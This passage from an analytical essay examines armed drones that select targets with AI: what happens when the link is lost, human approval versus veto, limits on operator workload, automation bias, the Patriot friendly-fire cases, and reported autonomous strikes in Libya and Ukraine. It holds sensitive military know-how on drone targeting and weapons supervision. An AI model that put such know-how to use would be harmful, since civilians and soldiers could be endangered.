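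An improvement is plausible, because the software takes over where jamming and signal delay cause the most trouble. Its size is less certain, because units may save the modules for better pilots or easier targets, and a "successful" strike may hit a tank without destroying it. None of these figures measures how often a guided drone hit the wrong thing. Such drones were scarce at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it contracted for that year.

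When software can lock on from farther away, more time can pass between the pilot's decision and the impact. According to CSIS, lock-on range has grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. At 100 km/h, that raises the delay from 11 seconds to 36, or to 72 at two kilometres. The longer range lets the pilot lock on before the drone meets jamming, but it also gives a bus more time to drive up to the target. A targeted truck might also pass behind trees, and the software might pick up a different truck on the other side. The drone would then attack a truck that nobody had approved, so it should break off if it loses sight of the target for more than a moment.

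### What is known about Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, attacked Russian bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with small drones it had smuggled in and moved by truck. According to official Ukrainian statements reported in Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SSU used 117 drones, though its head, Vasyl Maliuk, has also spoken of 150. There is little public evidence about the AI in the operation, though people often cite it as an example of AI in combat.

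The main evidence is a short statement by the SSU that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route using AI, and that the warhead went off automatically when a drone reached and touched a specific target. The service doesn't say how many drones switched or whether any of them hit an aircraft. It also doesn't explain whether the AI only followed the route or recognised the bombers too.

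Janes, a defence intelligence company, found some support for the first part. Footage shows control software that can fly a drone along a stored route, and Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets. Janes quotes the SSU's statement about AI but does not independently confirm it. The SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* adds that the drones had several types of communication, so an operator may have kept control after losing one signal.

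People had evidently chosen the targets beforehand. Interfax-Ukraine quotes Maliuk as saying that each operator had a specific aircraft to attack and a terrain model that included the route. The AI mode therefore looks more like a way to finish a planned attack than to choose new targets.

A stored route alone might not have been enough to hit the bombers. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) says the trucks stopped within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. With a drift of 1 percent of the distance flown, a drone without satellite navigation would have been 50 to 100 metres off, enough to miss a parked bomber. Either satellite navigation still worked or something else, probably a camera, helped with the last stretch. If the software was set to target any bomber of the right shape, the drone could also have hit a different bomber from the one assigned to its operator.

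The SSU's claim that the drones hit 41 aircraft also calls for some caution. Janes confirmed 12 destroyed and two damaged, with eight more possibly damaged. The true number could be higher, because satellite images and video may not show all the damage. Even if the AI worked exactly as the SSU says, its performance at military airfields is weak evidence of how such a fallback would perform in a town.

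### Should a drone lose authority when it loses contact?

The cautious rule is that a drone should be allowed to do less once it has lost contact. Under a 2012 Department of Defense policy, since superseded, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not to select any target that an operator had not already selected. Corbett's example is stricter, because his drones only search and report. The case for caution is that the attacks were acceptable partly because of an operator's judgement, and jamming does not improve the software's judgement. Without such a rule, enemy jamming or a friendly unit's badly placed jammer could turn an assistive drone into an autonomous weapon.

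*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan, predicts that whole formations of air, ground and sea drones will keep following a commander's orders when disconnected. Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukrainian operators already expect jamming or false signals to disrupt the link within minutes of launch. If losing contact always stopped an attack, the enemy could halt an entire formation with jammers.

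Their proposal is stricter than it first appears. Commanders would set boundaries, time limits, prohibited actions and abort criteria, and fail-safes would have to be "preprogrammed, not assumed". In one of their examples, drones may attack armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but need human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Nobody can give that confirmation without a link, so their drone, too, would lose its authority to attack there if the link failed.

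Petraeus and Flanagan also predict that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They describe a Ukrainian assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which people controlled every drone remotely. By their account, Ukraine lost no machines to Russian jamming because of careful planning and disciplined communications. They also warn that autonomous systems on both sides could escalate a fight within minutes without any commander intending it. Such a fight would be even harder to stop if nobody could reach the drones.

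The map in Carey's Lieber Institute article makes authority depend on place and time rather than on the link. It leaves out one benefit of the link, that someone might use it to recall the drone after a ceasefire.

A commander could choose between these rules by asking before take-off whether she would send the drone with the same orders and no link. If she would, losing contact takes away only her ability to recall or redirect it. If she was relying on an operator to check each target, the drone should stop choosing targets once the operator can't check them.

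By that test, a drone could continue a ten-minute hunt for radars in an empty area. So could an interceptor defending a base against drones, if it can tell them from other aircraft, because pausing would let the attackers through. Over a road with civilian traffic, a drone should stop choosing targets and return or report. A drone might still finish an approved attack on a tank in the open if only a few seconds remained and the abort tests still worked. A reconnaissance drone could usually continue, as long as it didn't attack.

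Groups of drones need a further rule. If thirty drones share a limit of ten attacks and jamming stops them from exchanging messages, none can count the others' attacks. Before launch, the commander has to either assign the ten attacks to particular drones or forbid any drone to attack while out of contact.

The river order combines the two approaches, since losing the link ends the drone's authority to attack near the village but not elsewhere. If fog cancels the helicopter flight while the link is down, the commander can't call the drone back. She could reduce this risk by letting its authority to attack expire ten minutes after the last contact. If the link failed at 04:35, the drone could attack until 04:45 and would then only search. But a radar that switched on at 04:50 would survive and could guide missiles at the helicopters if they flew after all.

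## Does human approval or a human veto give real control?

Even when the link works, an operator may be too slow to check every target. The harm this does depends partly on whether the drones need the operator's approval or the operator has only a veto.

### Thirty targets in a minute

Suppose the brigade sends out many drones at once to hunt enemy trucks, and within a minute their software reports 30 targets. One operator needs 5 seconds to check each target, so he can check only 12 in that minute. If the drones need his approval to attack, they don't attack the other 18, but if he only has a veto, they attack all 18 without anyone having looked at them.

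The consequences of each arrangement depend on how often the software is wrong. Suppose 5 of the 30 are really civilian trucks. If they are spread evenly, the operator sees 2 of them among his 12. Suppose he recognises both.

| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy trucks attacked | 10 | 25 |
| Enemy trucks left alone | 15 | 0 |
| Civilian trucks attacked | 0 | 3 |

The veto destroys 15 more enemy trucks and 3 civilian ones. To compare the two defaults, let q be the share of unreviewed targets that are mistakes, L the harm of attacking a mistaken target and M the harm of letting a genuine one go. Attacking by default does less harm only if

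qL < (1 − q)M.

Here q is 3 out of 18, or one sixth, so the veto is better only if hitting a civilian truck is less than five times as bad as missing an enemy one. Few commanders would accept that weighting for supply trucks. An attack that breaks the rules on distinction or precaution is unlawful whether or not the inequality holds.

Approval protects civilians only if the operator is free to leave targets waiting. The approval column is calculated for an operator who spends 5 seconds on each target and lets the queue grow. If he feels pressed to clear the queue, he can handle all 30 targets by spending 2 seconds on each. But if 2 seconds is only long enough to tap "approve", the drones attack all 25 enemy trucks and all 5 civilian ones, which is worse for civilians than having a careful operator with a veto.

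Whether an operator can use a veto depends on how long the drone waits before it attacks. Suppose a new target appears every 2 seconds, each drone waits 25 seconds for an objection, and the operator takes 5 seconds to check each target. If he checks them in order, he finishes the seventh 2 seconds before the attack and the eighth 1 second too late, and he falls further behind with each check after that. He could still review 12 targets in time by skipping those whose attacks he can no longer stop, but only if he noticed that he had fallen behind and the screen showed him which attacks he could still stop.

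### How many drones can one person manage?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can manage the "fan-out". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up:

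fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The division gives the number of other robots a person can attend to while the first works alone, and the "plus one" is the first robot.

The number of armed drones one operator can control depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. If a drone can fly and search safely for 10 minutes unattended and each check takes 5 seconds, the formula gives 600 / 5 + 1 = 121 drones. But if the drone attacks 25 seconds after it reports a target, the operator must start the 5-second check within 20 seconds, and the formula gives only 20 / 5 + 1 = 5 drones. If all five report a target at the same moment, the operator finishes the last check just as the 25 seconds run out, and a sixth drone would attack unreviewed. A manufacturer who advertises that one person can control a hundred drones may be basing the neglect time on safe flying and searching,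 while the commander needs it based on the time available to review an attack.

The formula assumes that the robots are identical, that one robot's performance doesn't affect another's, and that the person turns to each robot as soon as it needs attention.

Experiments have produced much smaller numbers than 121. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper, Olsen and Wood had 8 people race to find 10 targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person and cash prizes for the fastest. Over 64 runs, the average number of robots making progress at once was 1.46 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.11 for robots that planned a way round them. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.09. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, their average fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because they got into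 trouble sooner. Fast attack drones over a cluttered town combine the two conditions that lowered the count, high speed and many obstacles.

Olsen and Wood left the "plus one" out of their formula because they measured how long a robot stayed active after a command, including any time the person spent watching it. Their results therefore don't test Crandall's formula directly. Crandall and colleagues tested it by measuring neglect and interaction times with 13 people, predicting how long teams of three simulated robots would take to reach a set of goals, and then having 24 other people manage such teams. Most predictions were close, but in the more complex mazes, people using the simpler controls finished faster than predicted. They had spread the robots out and ignored any robot with no goal nearby.

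Ignoring a robot was a sensible way to cope in a maze, where an ignored robot just sits in a corner. It would also be fairly safe with drones that need approval to attack. But if a drone attacks unless someone objects, ignoring it means accepting whatever it attacks.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, drop the assumption that people respond at once. They add the time a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because he hasn't noticed that this one needs him:

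fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the waiting time in the river example averages 5 seconds, the estimate falls from 5 drones to 3 (20 / 10 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell took waiting times from a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including those times cut the estimated fan-out by up to 67 percent, and most of the delay came from operators failing to notice a problem.

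One version of the simulation used "management by exception", in which the system acts unless the operator steps in. This is close to a veto and should shorten the queue because the operator has less to do, but the estimate still fell by 36 percent. Cummings and Mitchell point out that attention can lapse under a heavy workload and also, through boredom, under a light one. An operator with a veto may watch hours of correct decisions before one he needs to stop.

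In some studies, operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. An operator who takes five seconds to check each target is busy all the time at 12 checks a minute. Staying below 70 percent would limit the operator to about 8 checks, so if 30 targets appeared in that minute, 22 would go unreviewed.

Even the corrected formula may overestimate how many robots one operator can manage. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. A nervous operator checks on each robot too early and so manages fewer than he could. In their experiment, the two most common earlier models both overestimated how many robots people managed.

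A project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seems to contradict these small numbers. At US Army urban training sites, one "swarm commander" directed a mixed group of ground and air robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. It found that the commander completed the missions even though their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one demanding experiment over several days, the people in control were overloaded only 3 percent of the time.

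The result is impressive, but a person can direct a hundred robots as a group without examining what each one is about to do. The 3 percent measures workload, so it doesn't show how many wrong targets a commander would catch. It also amounts to nearly two minutes in every hour, and an enemy attack could easily cause those two minutes. At the rate in the invented case, 60 targets could appear in that time.

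### Will the operator catch the mistake?

An operator who has enough time may still agree with the machine when he shouldn't because of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues in an April 2026 paper that this bias turns supervision of autonomous weapons into rubber-stamping. ARI reports that people under time pressure scrutinise suggestions less and accept more of them, citing a 2004 conference paper by Cummings and a 2012 review in a medical informatics journal.

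That is plausible, and it matters for the table above, which assumed that the operator recognised both civilian trucks. But ARI doesn't report how large the effect is. A commander needs to know whether operators using her equipment at her tempo overlook one wrong target in twenty or one in two. The rate could well differ between a doctor reading a scan and a soldier looking at a thermal image of a truck.

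People can also trust machines too little. In videotapes of their early trials, Olsen and Wood saw users redirect robots before the robots got stuck and set them only short, easy goals. Those users could see the dead end ahead on the screen. An operator who sees a blurred shape labeled "truck, 94 percent" has no such clue that the software is about to fail, and the label may influence what he thinks he sees.

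A human check adds most when the operator has information the software lacks. An operator who sees only the image the software has already scored may repeat its mistake, such as misidentifying a water tank. A view from a second drone, a list of the day's aid convoys or a radio link to nearby troops gives the operator a better chance of catching the error. Each source takes time to consult, so a 5-second check usually leaves most of them out.

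The Cipher Brief suggests that armed forces detect rubber-stamping by auditing how often people overrule the software and treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. This is useful, but the approval rate is hard to interpret without the software's error rate. In the invented case, a careful operator approves about 83 percent of targets, so 100 percent would be alarming. If the software were right 99 times out of 100, a careful operator would approve 99 percent, so a rate near 100 percent would be expected. Trainers could learn more by mixing known false targets into a simulated mission and counting how many the operator rejects.

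The Cipher Brief also asks when human validation becomes a fiction, using the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers doesn't fire weapons, and people still validate the targets. Checking all 12,000 would take one person about 17 hours a week at 5 seconds each. At one minute each it would take 200 hours, or five people working 40 hours each, and at ten minutes it would take fifty people. A large army could find fifty people if it thought the checks were worth it. Volume alone therefore doesn't make careful review impossible, at least for targets such as depots and bunkers that will still be there in an hour. A burst of moving targets is harder to review, because extra staff help only if they are already at their screens when it starts.

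### Aegis and Patriot

Air-defence crews faced this problem long before armed drones did. Carey notes in his Lieber Institute article that Aegis commanders choose among prepared programs, called doctrines, which can set different levels of autonomy for different expected threats. For example, a commander might let the ship fire automatically at anything that behaves like an incoming missile but require approval before it fires at anything that might be an aircraft.

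A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together and the crew spends 5 seconds on each, the last approval comes as the missiles hit. So the commander has to decide beforehand which mistakes she is prepared to risk, and the crew's veto is only a backup. An Aegis ship has advantages that a drone over a road lacks. Few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile, and according to ARI the older air-defence systems use if-then rules whose results engineers can trace.

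Human oversight can fail, as it did with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado jet and later an American F/A-18. The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, so little time that ARI concludes it made no practical difference whether the system was in automatic or manual mode. ARI's account relies on a 2017 report by John Hawley, who had also studied the Patriot for the US Army Research Laboratory.

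After the Tornado, the Army tried to restore human control by keeping launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. In the second case, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status. The director meant only to prepare them, but the system was already set to engage and fired as soon as they were ready. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

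The second shootdown looks more like a badly designed approval than a human ratifying a machine's decision, which is how ARI presents it. The Army had added a human step, but it didn't require anyone to approve a particular target. The director could take that step for another reason and cause an attack he hadn't intended. More time to study the aircraft would have helped only if he had realised he was about to fire. Approval should therefore be a separate action that names the target, and no other command should count as approval.

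The two cases also call for different remedies. Better training or a clearer display might have prevented the second, but neither would have given the operator in the Tornado case more time. Better identification of friendly aircraft might have kept the Tornado from appearing as a threat. ARI cites research by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who argue that decades of automated air defence have made this diminished human role seem normal. If they are right, armed forces may give people the same role in operating offensive drones without asking whether the reasons for it still apply.

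### When waiting costs lives

Those reasons are strongest when someone is already under attack. Rebecca Grant reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2014 that land-based Phalanx guns, which automatically track and fire at incoming projectiles, had made more than 100 interceptions at US bases in Iraq by 2010. American policy already allowed supervised weapons of this kind to defend crewed bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Grant gives no count of mistaken shots, so her figure is better evidence of the guns' usefulness than of their accuracy.

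Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief. The publication argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cause more military and civilian deaths than letting a supervised system fire within a fraction of a second under rules set in advance. The article gives no results for Octopus, such as how often it hits the wrong aircraft or how often a supervisor has stopped it, so it is evidence of what the designers intended but not yet of how well the supervision works.

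The argument is sound if the interceptor can recognise its targets. Suppose the 30 targets in the invented case are attack drones on their way to a city. Requiring approval lets 18 of them through, and each may hit an apartment building. A veto lets the interceptors attack those 18 unreviewed, and the main risks are hitting a friendly aircraft or dropping wreckage on a street. If one unreviewed target in a hundred is a friendly drone, attacking by default does less harm as long as hitting that drone is less than 99 times as bad as letting an enemy drone through. That is plainly the case here, because the friendly drone has no crew.

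A rescue helicopter in the same airspace would change the answer. The commander could route helicopters away from the interceptors or suspend automatic fire while one is crossing. She would have to arrange this before the attack, since a supervisor who can't review 18 drones in a minute can't be relied on to spot a helicopter among them.

The word "defensive" is also imprecise. An interceptor that meets drones over a city is defending it, and so, in a sense, is a drone that crosses the border to destroy their launch site. But at the launch site the defender usually has more time, and people who aren't attacking anyone may be nearby. The case for a veto depends on the defender having little time and a recognisable target, so a mission's protective purpose alone doesn't justify one.

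### Is hurried approval only a signature?

Carey argues that requiring human approval of every attack is no longer workable as the main safeguard. Approval depends on a link to the drone, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He calls a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". In his view, an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature" rather than exercising judgement.

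The first claim is largely right about responsibility. If an operator taps "approve" every 2 seconds because his commander wants the queue cleared, he formally approves each attack, but the commander has made the important decision by setting the pace. An investigator who blamed only the operator would miss the commander's role. DiNapoli similarly urges the Pentagon to judge its systems by whether people have meaningful control over them at every stage, from development to use.

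Requiring approval can limit the damage even when the operator exercises no judgement. Suppose he trusts the software and approves every target, taking 5 seconds over each. In a minute the drones attack 12 targets, of which 2 are civilian trucks. If the drones instead attack unless he vetoes, and he never does, they attack 30 targets in the same minute, of which 5 are civilian trucks. His judgement adds nothing in either case, but approval slows the attacks, so if the second strike turns out to have hit an aid truck, someone may have time to stop the rest.

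A 5-second look may also catch an obvious mistake, such as a bus that the software has labelled as a truck. Testing could show how often it does, and Carey offers no measurements showing that it never does.

Human approval could still be "worse than none at all" in one situation. If a commander relaxes the other limits because a human will approve each attack, and the human then approves everything, civilians may be in more danger than under strict limits with no approval. The mistake would be to count on approval twice, as a reason to widen the search area and as a check on what the drones find there. Carey's proposal to tie autonomy to a map doesn't require giving up approval, which he accepts is still workable where drones use fibre-optic cables or the enemy isn't jamming. A commander could set the map's limits as if there were no human approval, then add approval wherever the operator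 has time for it.

### Would five seconds be enough?

ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that training and good screen design can't help an operator who doesn't have a few seconds to think. It also argues that the law should keep a human in the decision by default and make armed forces justify removing one.

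The number comes from research on how quickly people can understand a situation. According to ARI, people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture, keep improving until about 7, and gain less and less from further time. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian defence report on telling friend from foe. Drivers are a doubtful guide to drone operators, because a driver glancing up at a motorway sees familiar objects and has to work out where the other cars are. An operator looking at a truck from above needs to know whose it is, and he may have to ask somebody because looking for longer may not tell him.

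ARI's proposed legal minimum of five seconds also fits poorly with its discussion of the Patriot, where it says that a person can't properly assess and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the ten seconds in the Tornado case included the missile's flight to impact. ARI also acknowledges that five seconds is the bottom of the range in which judgement is possible and doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight. Still, a manufacturer could easily treat the minimum as the standard and build a system that allows only five seconds.

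The proposed law would probably have exempted Patriot because it is a defensive system that often has only seconds to act. The Patriot shootdowns that ARI cites to show the danger could therefore have happened even with the law in force.

A minimum delay for each attack doesn't ensure that anyone reviews it. Suppose each drone in the invented case reports a target, waits 5 seconds for a veto and then attacks. A new target appears every 2 seconds, and the operator can finish checking one only if he starts the moment it appears. While he checks the first, the second and third appear too soon for him to check, and he is next free for the fourth. At best he reviews 10 of the 30, and the drones attack the other 20 unreviewed after waiting the full 5 seconds. If all 30 appear at once, he reviews one. ARI describes its proposal as keeping humans "in the loop", but a delay does that only if the weapon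 also needs human approval before it fires.

A limit on workload would address this more directly. The law or the rules of engagement could require that an operator have at least 5 seconds, and preferably longer, for each target with nothing else to check, and that the drones hold their fire whenever the queue is too long for that. The Cipher Brief proposes a similar cap on how many priority alerts one analyst may receive in a given time. Some genuine targets would escape under such a limit, as they do under human approval in the first table.

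Commanders can reduce that drawback when they write the mission order. The drone at the river may attack only twice in 40 minutes, so one operator could spend several minutes on each approval near the village if the link held and the radar didn't move. With thirty such drones, the operator might face 60 approvals, or one every 40 seconds on average. But enemy crews who know that transmitting reveals their position may keep their radars off until they hear the helicopters. If all 60 requests came in the last five minutes, the operator would have an average of 5 seconds for each.

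## What has happened when drones chose their own targets in combat?

Some drones have software meant to pick a target and attack it without an operator's approval. There is little public evidence of such attacks, and much of it comes from interested parties. Showing that a drone had no pilot isn't enough, because it may only have followed a stored route or finished an attack on a target a person chose. Those cases don't count here, which, as far as outsiders can tell, excludes Operation Spiderweb. In the cases below, software reportedly chose what to attack from whatever it found.

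| Case | What people fixed | What the software reportedly chose | Reported result | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-homing loitering weapons, since the 1980s | An area and a list of radar signals | Which transmitting radar to hit | Few public details | Makers and armed forces |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Possibly retreating troops and vehicles | No death clearly linked to it | UN investigators |
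| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | An area | Anything in it | Two soldiers dead, one truck hit | A Ukrainian drone maker |
| V2U, since 2025 | Probably a route or an area | Objects it could recognise | Mostly unknown | Ukrainian military intelligence and a ministry adviser |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | One petrol station | Probably propane tanks | Hit a building; three civilians dead | Ukrainian investigators |

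### Radar hunters and the Kargu-2

Like the drone at the river, the oldest of these weapons target radars. Israel's Harpy, a propeller-driven drone from the late 1980s, circles over an area and dives at a radar whose signal matches one in its memory. People choose the area and the list of signals, and the drone's software determines which radar to attack and when. Britain's ALARM missile, which the Royal Air Force fired in the 1991 Gulf War, could hang from a parachute and wait for a radar to switch on.

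There are few public accounts of Harpy attacks. Azerbaijan's 2020 strikes with the Harop, a later Israeli drone, are much better known. But an operator can choose the Harop's target through its camera, so those strikes are weak evidence of how well a drone chooses targets on its own.

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya named it in an account of fighting a year earlier, when the UN-recognised government's forces pursued commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers then reported that a drone had killed a person on its own for the first time.

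The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do without a data link to an operator, but it didn't identify anyone the drone had killed or show that one had attacked in that mode. It also wrote that drones had engaged the troops "remotely", which could mean that people were flying them. The manufacturer, STM, maintains that an operator has to order the attack. The report is good evidence that someone used the Kargu-2 in Libya, but it does little to show that the drone chose a target there.

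### Ten drones near Bakhmut

New Scientist published a named witness's account of the Ukrainian case on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He said that two years earlier Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). A second Small Wars Journal article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications link before they began to search.

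The account of the attack comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

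Kokhanovskyy may well know what happened, but he sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. His account is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for his own side, as Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. The evidence that the drones killed anyone is weaker. Footage taken afterwards can show two bodies in a field, but it can't easily show whether they were killed by these drones or by a shell that morning. To be confident, someone would need pictures of the same ground from just before the attack.

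Reports that the drones were pre-programmed also raise doubt about whether they chose their own targets, as weapons technology expert Amy McAuliffe notes in *Lethal algorithms*. If scouts had already found the truck and someone loaded its coordinates, the drones only had to fly there. If people entered only the boundaries of a search area and left the search to the software, the drones fit every definition of an autonomous weapon.

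The order to destroy "everything" is at least as troubling as the missing link. It in effect specified an area but no target profile, so the people who drew the area bore all the responsibility for distinguishing soldiers from civilians. That could be defensible for a trench that only enemy fighters occupy, but it would be reckless in a town where residents are still living in their cellars. The published accounts don't give the area's boundaries.

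### Russia's V2U

Ukrainian troops have shot down and taken apart several of Russia's V2U strike drones, so more is known about their equipment. On 9 June 2025, Hubina reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Russian forces were then using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine. They sent it out in groups of two to about six, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

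Early V2Us also carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let a pilot fly the drone over the mobile phone network. According to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026), the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported in September 2025 that he had just examined a third captured V2U that had no modem. Those drones had no communications link at all and probably navigated by comparing the camera picture with stored photographs of the ground.

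The missing modem is strong evidence that no person chose a target during the flight, but it doesn't show that the software chose one, because people could have loaded a single destination before launch. Reports of strikes don't show who or what chose the target either. A V2U hit an industrial district of Kharkiv on 1 January 2026, but Telegraf had no information about the damage and doesn't say what the drone was looking for.

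Beskrestnov has also written that these drones attacked crowds at a market, though Telegraf's quotation gives no date, place or number of victims. Russian planners may have programmed the market as the destination, in which case they chose to attack civilians. Or they may have sent the drone to search a wider area, where its software selected the crowd, perhaps because it misclassified the vans and stalls as military vehicles. An investigator would need the drone's stored instructions to tell which happened.

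### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators say they have read such instructions from another Russian drone, the Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that explodes on impact and normally needs a pilot with a radio link. On 3 July 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported a warning from Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that Russian forces were using large numbers of a version without a pilot. On the evening of 6 July, a drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The first official count, reported in RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), was two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The final death toll was three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

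Meduza's *NYT* (2026) retells a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. It reports that Ukrainian officials and experts believe operators directed the drone to the petrol station and left the software to pick the exact object there, probably propane tanks. The drone never reached them, and The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded nearby.

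The best physical evidence comes from other drones. The newspaper's reporters saw two that had failed to explode in earlier attacks and photographed a Jetson Orin in each, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the module was its product. Russian forces were sending out drones with enough computing power to recognise objects, but the same computer can help a drone steer by landmarks, so finding one doesn't show which task it was installed for.

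Investigators also found no antennas for a control link, and none of the roughly six drones in the group that included the fatal one was transmitting radio signals. This makes a pilot unlikely, but *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an account in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without antennas could have followed a stored route. Control through a fibre-optic cable would also explain the lack of radio signals, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that same week that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. However, investigators would probably have noticed a spool of cable in the wreckage, so this explanation seems less likely.

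The claim that software chose the target therefore depends on the files. The experts say the computer's memory was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain, along with code that showed which objects people had trained the drone to recognise and attack. Rzeczpospolita reports that these included propane tanks. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov says these drones usually run YOLOv5, a freely available recognition program. Its standard version recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, but not propane tanks, so somebody would have had to train it to recognise them. This makes the Ukrainian account more convincing, provided the experts described the files accurately. No published account reproduces the code for outsiders to check.

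Meduza notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The link between that drone and the photographed ones depends on the account of Ukrainian investigators. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed the autonomous targeting. The drone hit a building before it reached whatever it was aiming at, so the point of impact doesn't reveal its target. The drone was probably flying without a pilot, and it is plausible that its software was searching for propane tanks, but no published evidence shows what it had selected in its last seconds.

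Some of this caution disappeared as the story spread. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed. The Insider reports her judgement without that condition.

### Was it fully autonomous?

McAuliffe calls the drone in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) partly autonomous, because people had picked the general target area. Both descriptions can seem reasonable under the American definitions, which depend on what the operators selected as the target, and the wreckage might not show that. The drone resembles a semi-autonomous weapon if the operators selected this petrol station and the software only picked which part of it to hit, but it was an autonomous one if they sent it to the neighbourhood to attack any propane tanks it found.

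People had certainly chosen petrol stations as a type of target. 24 Kanal's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* lists strikes on them in Sumy, Izium, Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv between 4 and 6 July. The Izium strike killed a 19-year-old worker, and preliminary information suggested that it was carried out with Tornado-S rocket artillery. Russian forces were attacking petrol stations with several kinds of weapon, including the AI drone.

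This affects how much of the blame falls on the software. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but by the investigators' account they had also selected the place. They could expect customers at a city petrol station in the evening, and the fire might have killed more people if the drone had hit the propane tanks as planned. The software's known failure was not steering round a building. Better recognition software would not have made the station a lawful target, and a human pilot might have attacked it too.

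### Why did some reports still say people were in control?

In November 2026, states met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons. NPR's report on the meeting, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (carried by WGCU), said that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. It cited experts who thought weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves were only months away. Just before the meeting, Castellanos-Jankiewicz had written that such weapons had already killed soldiers near Bakhmut and civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

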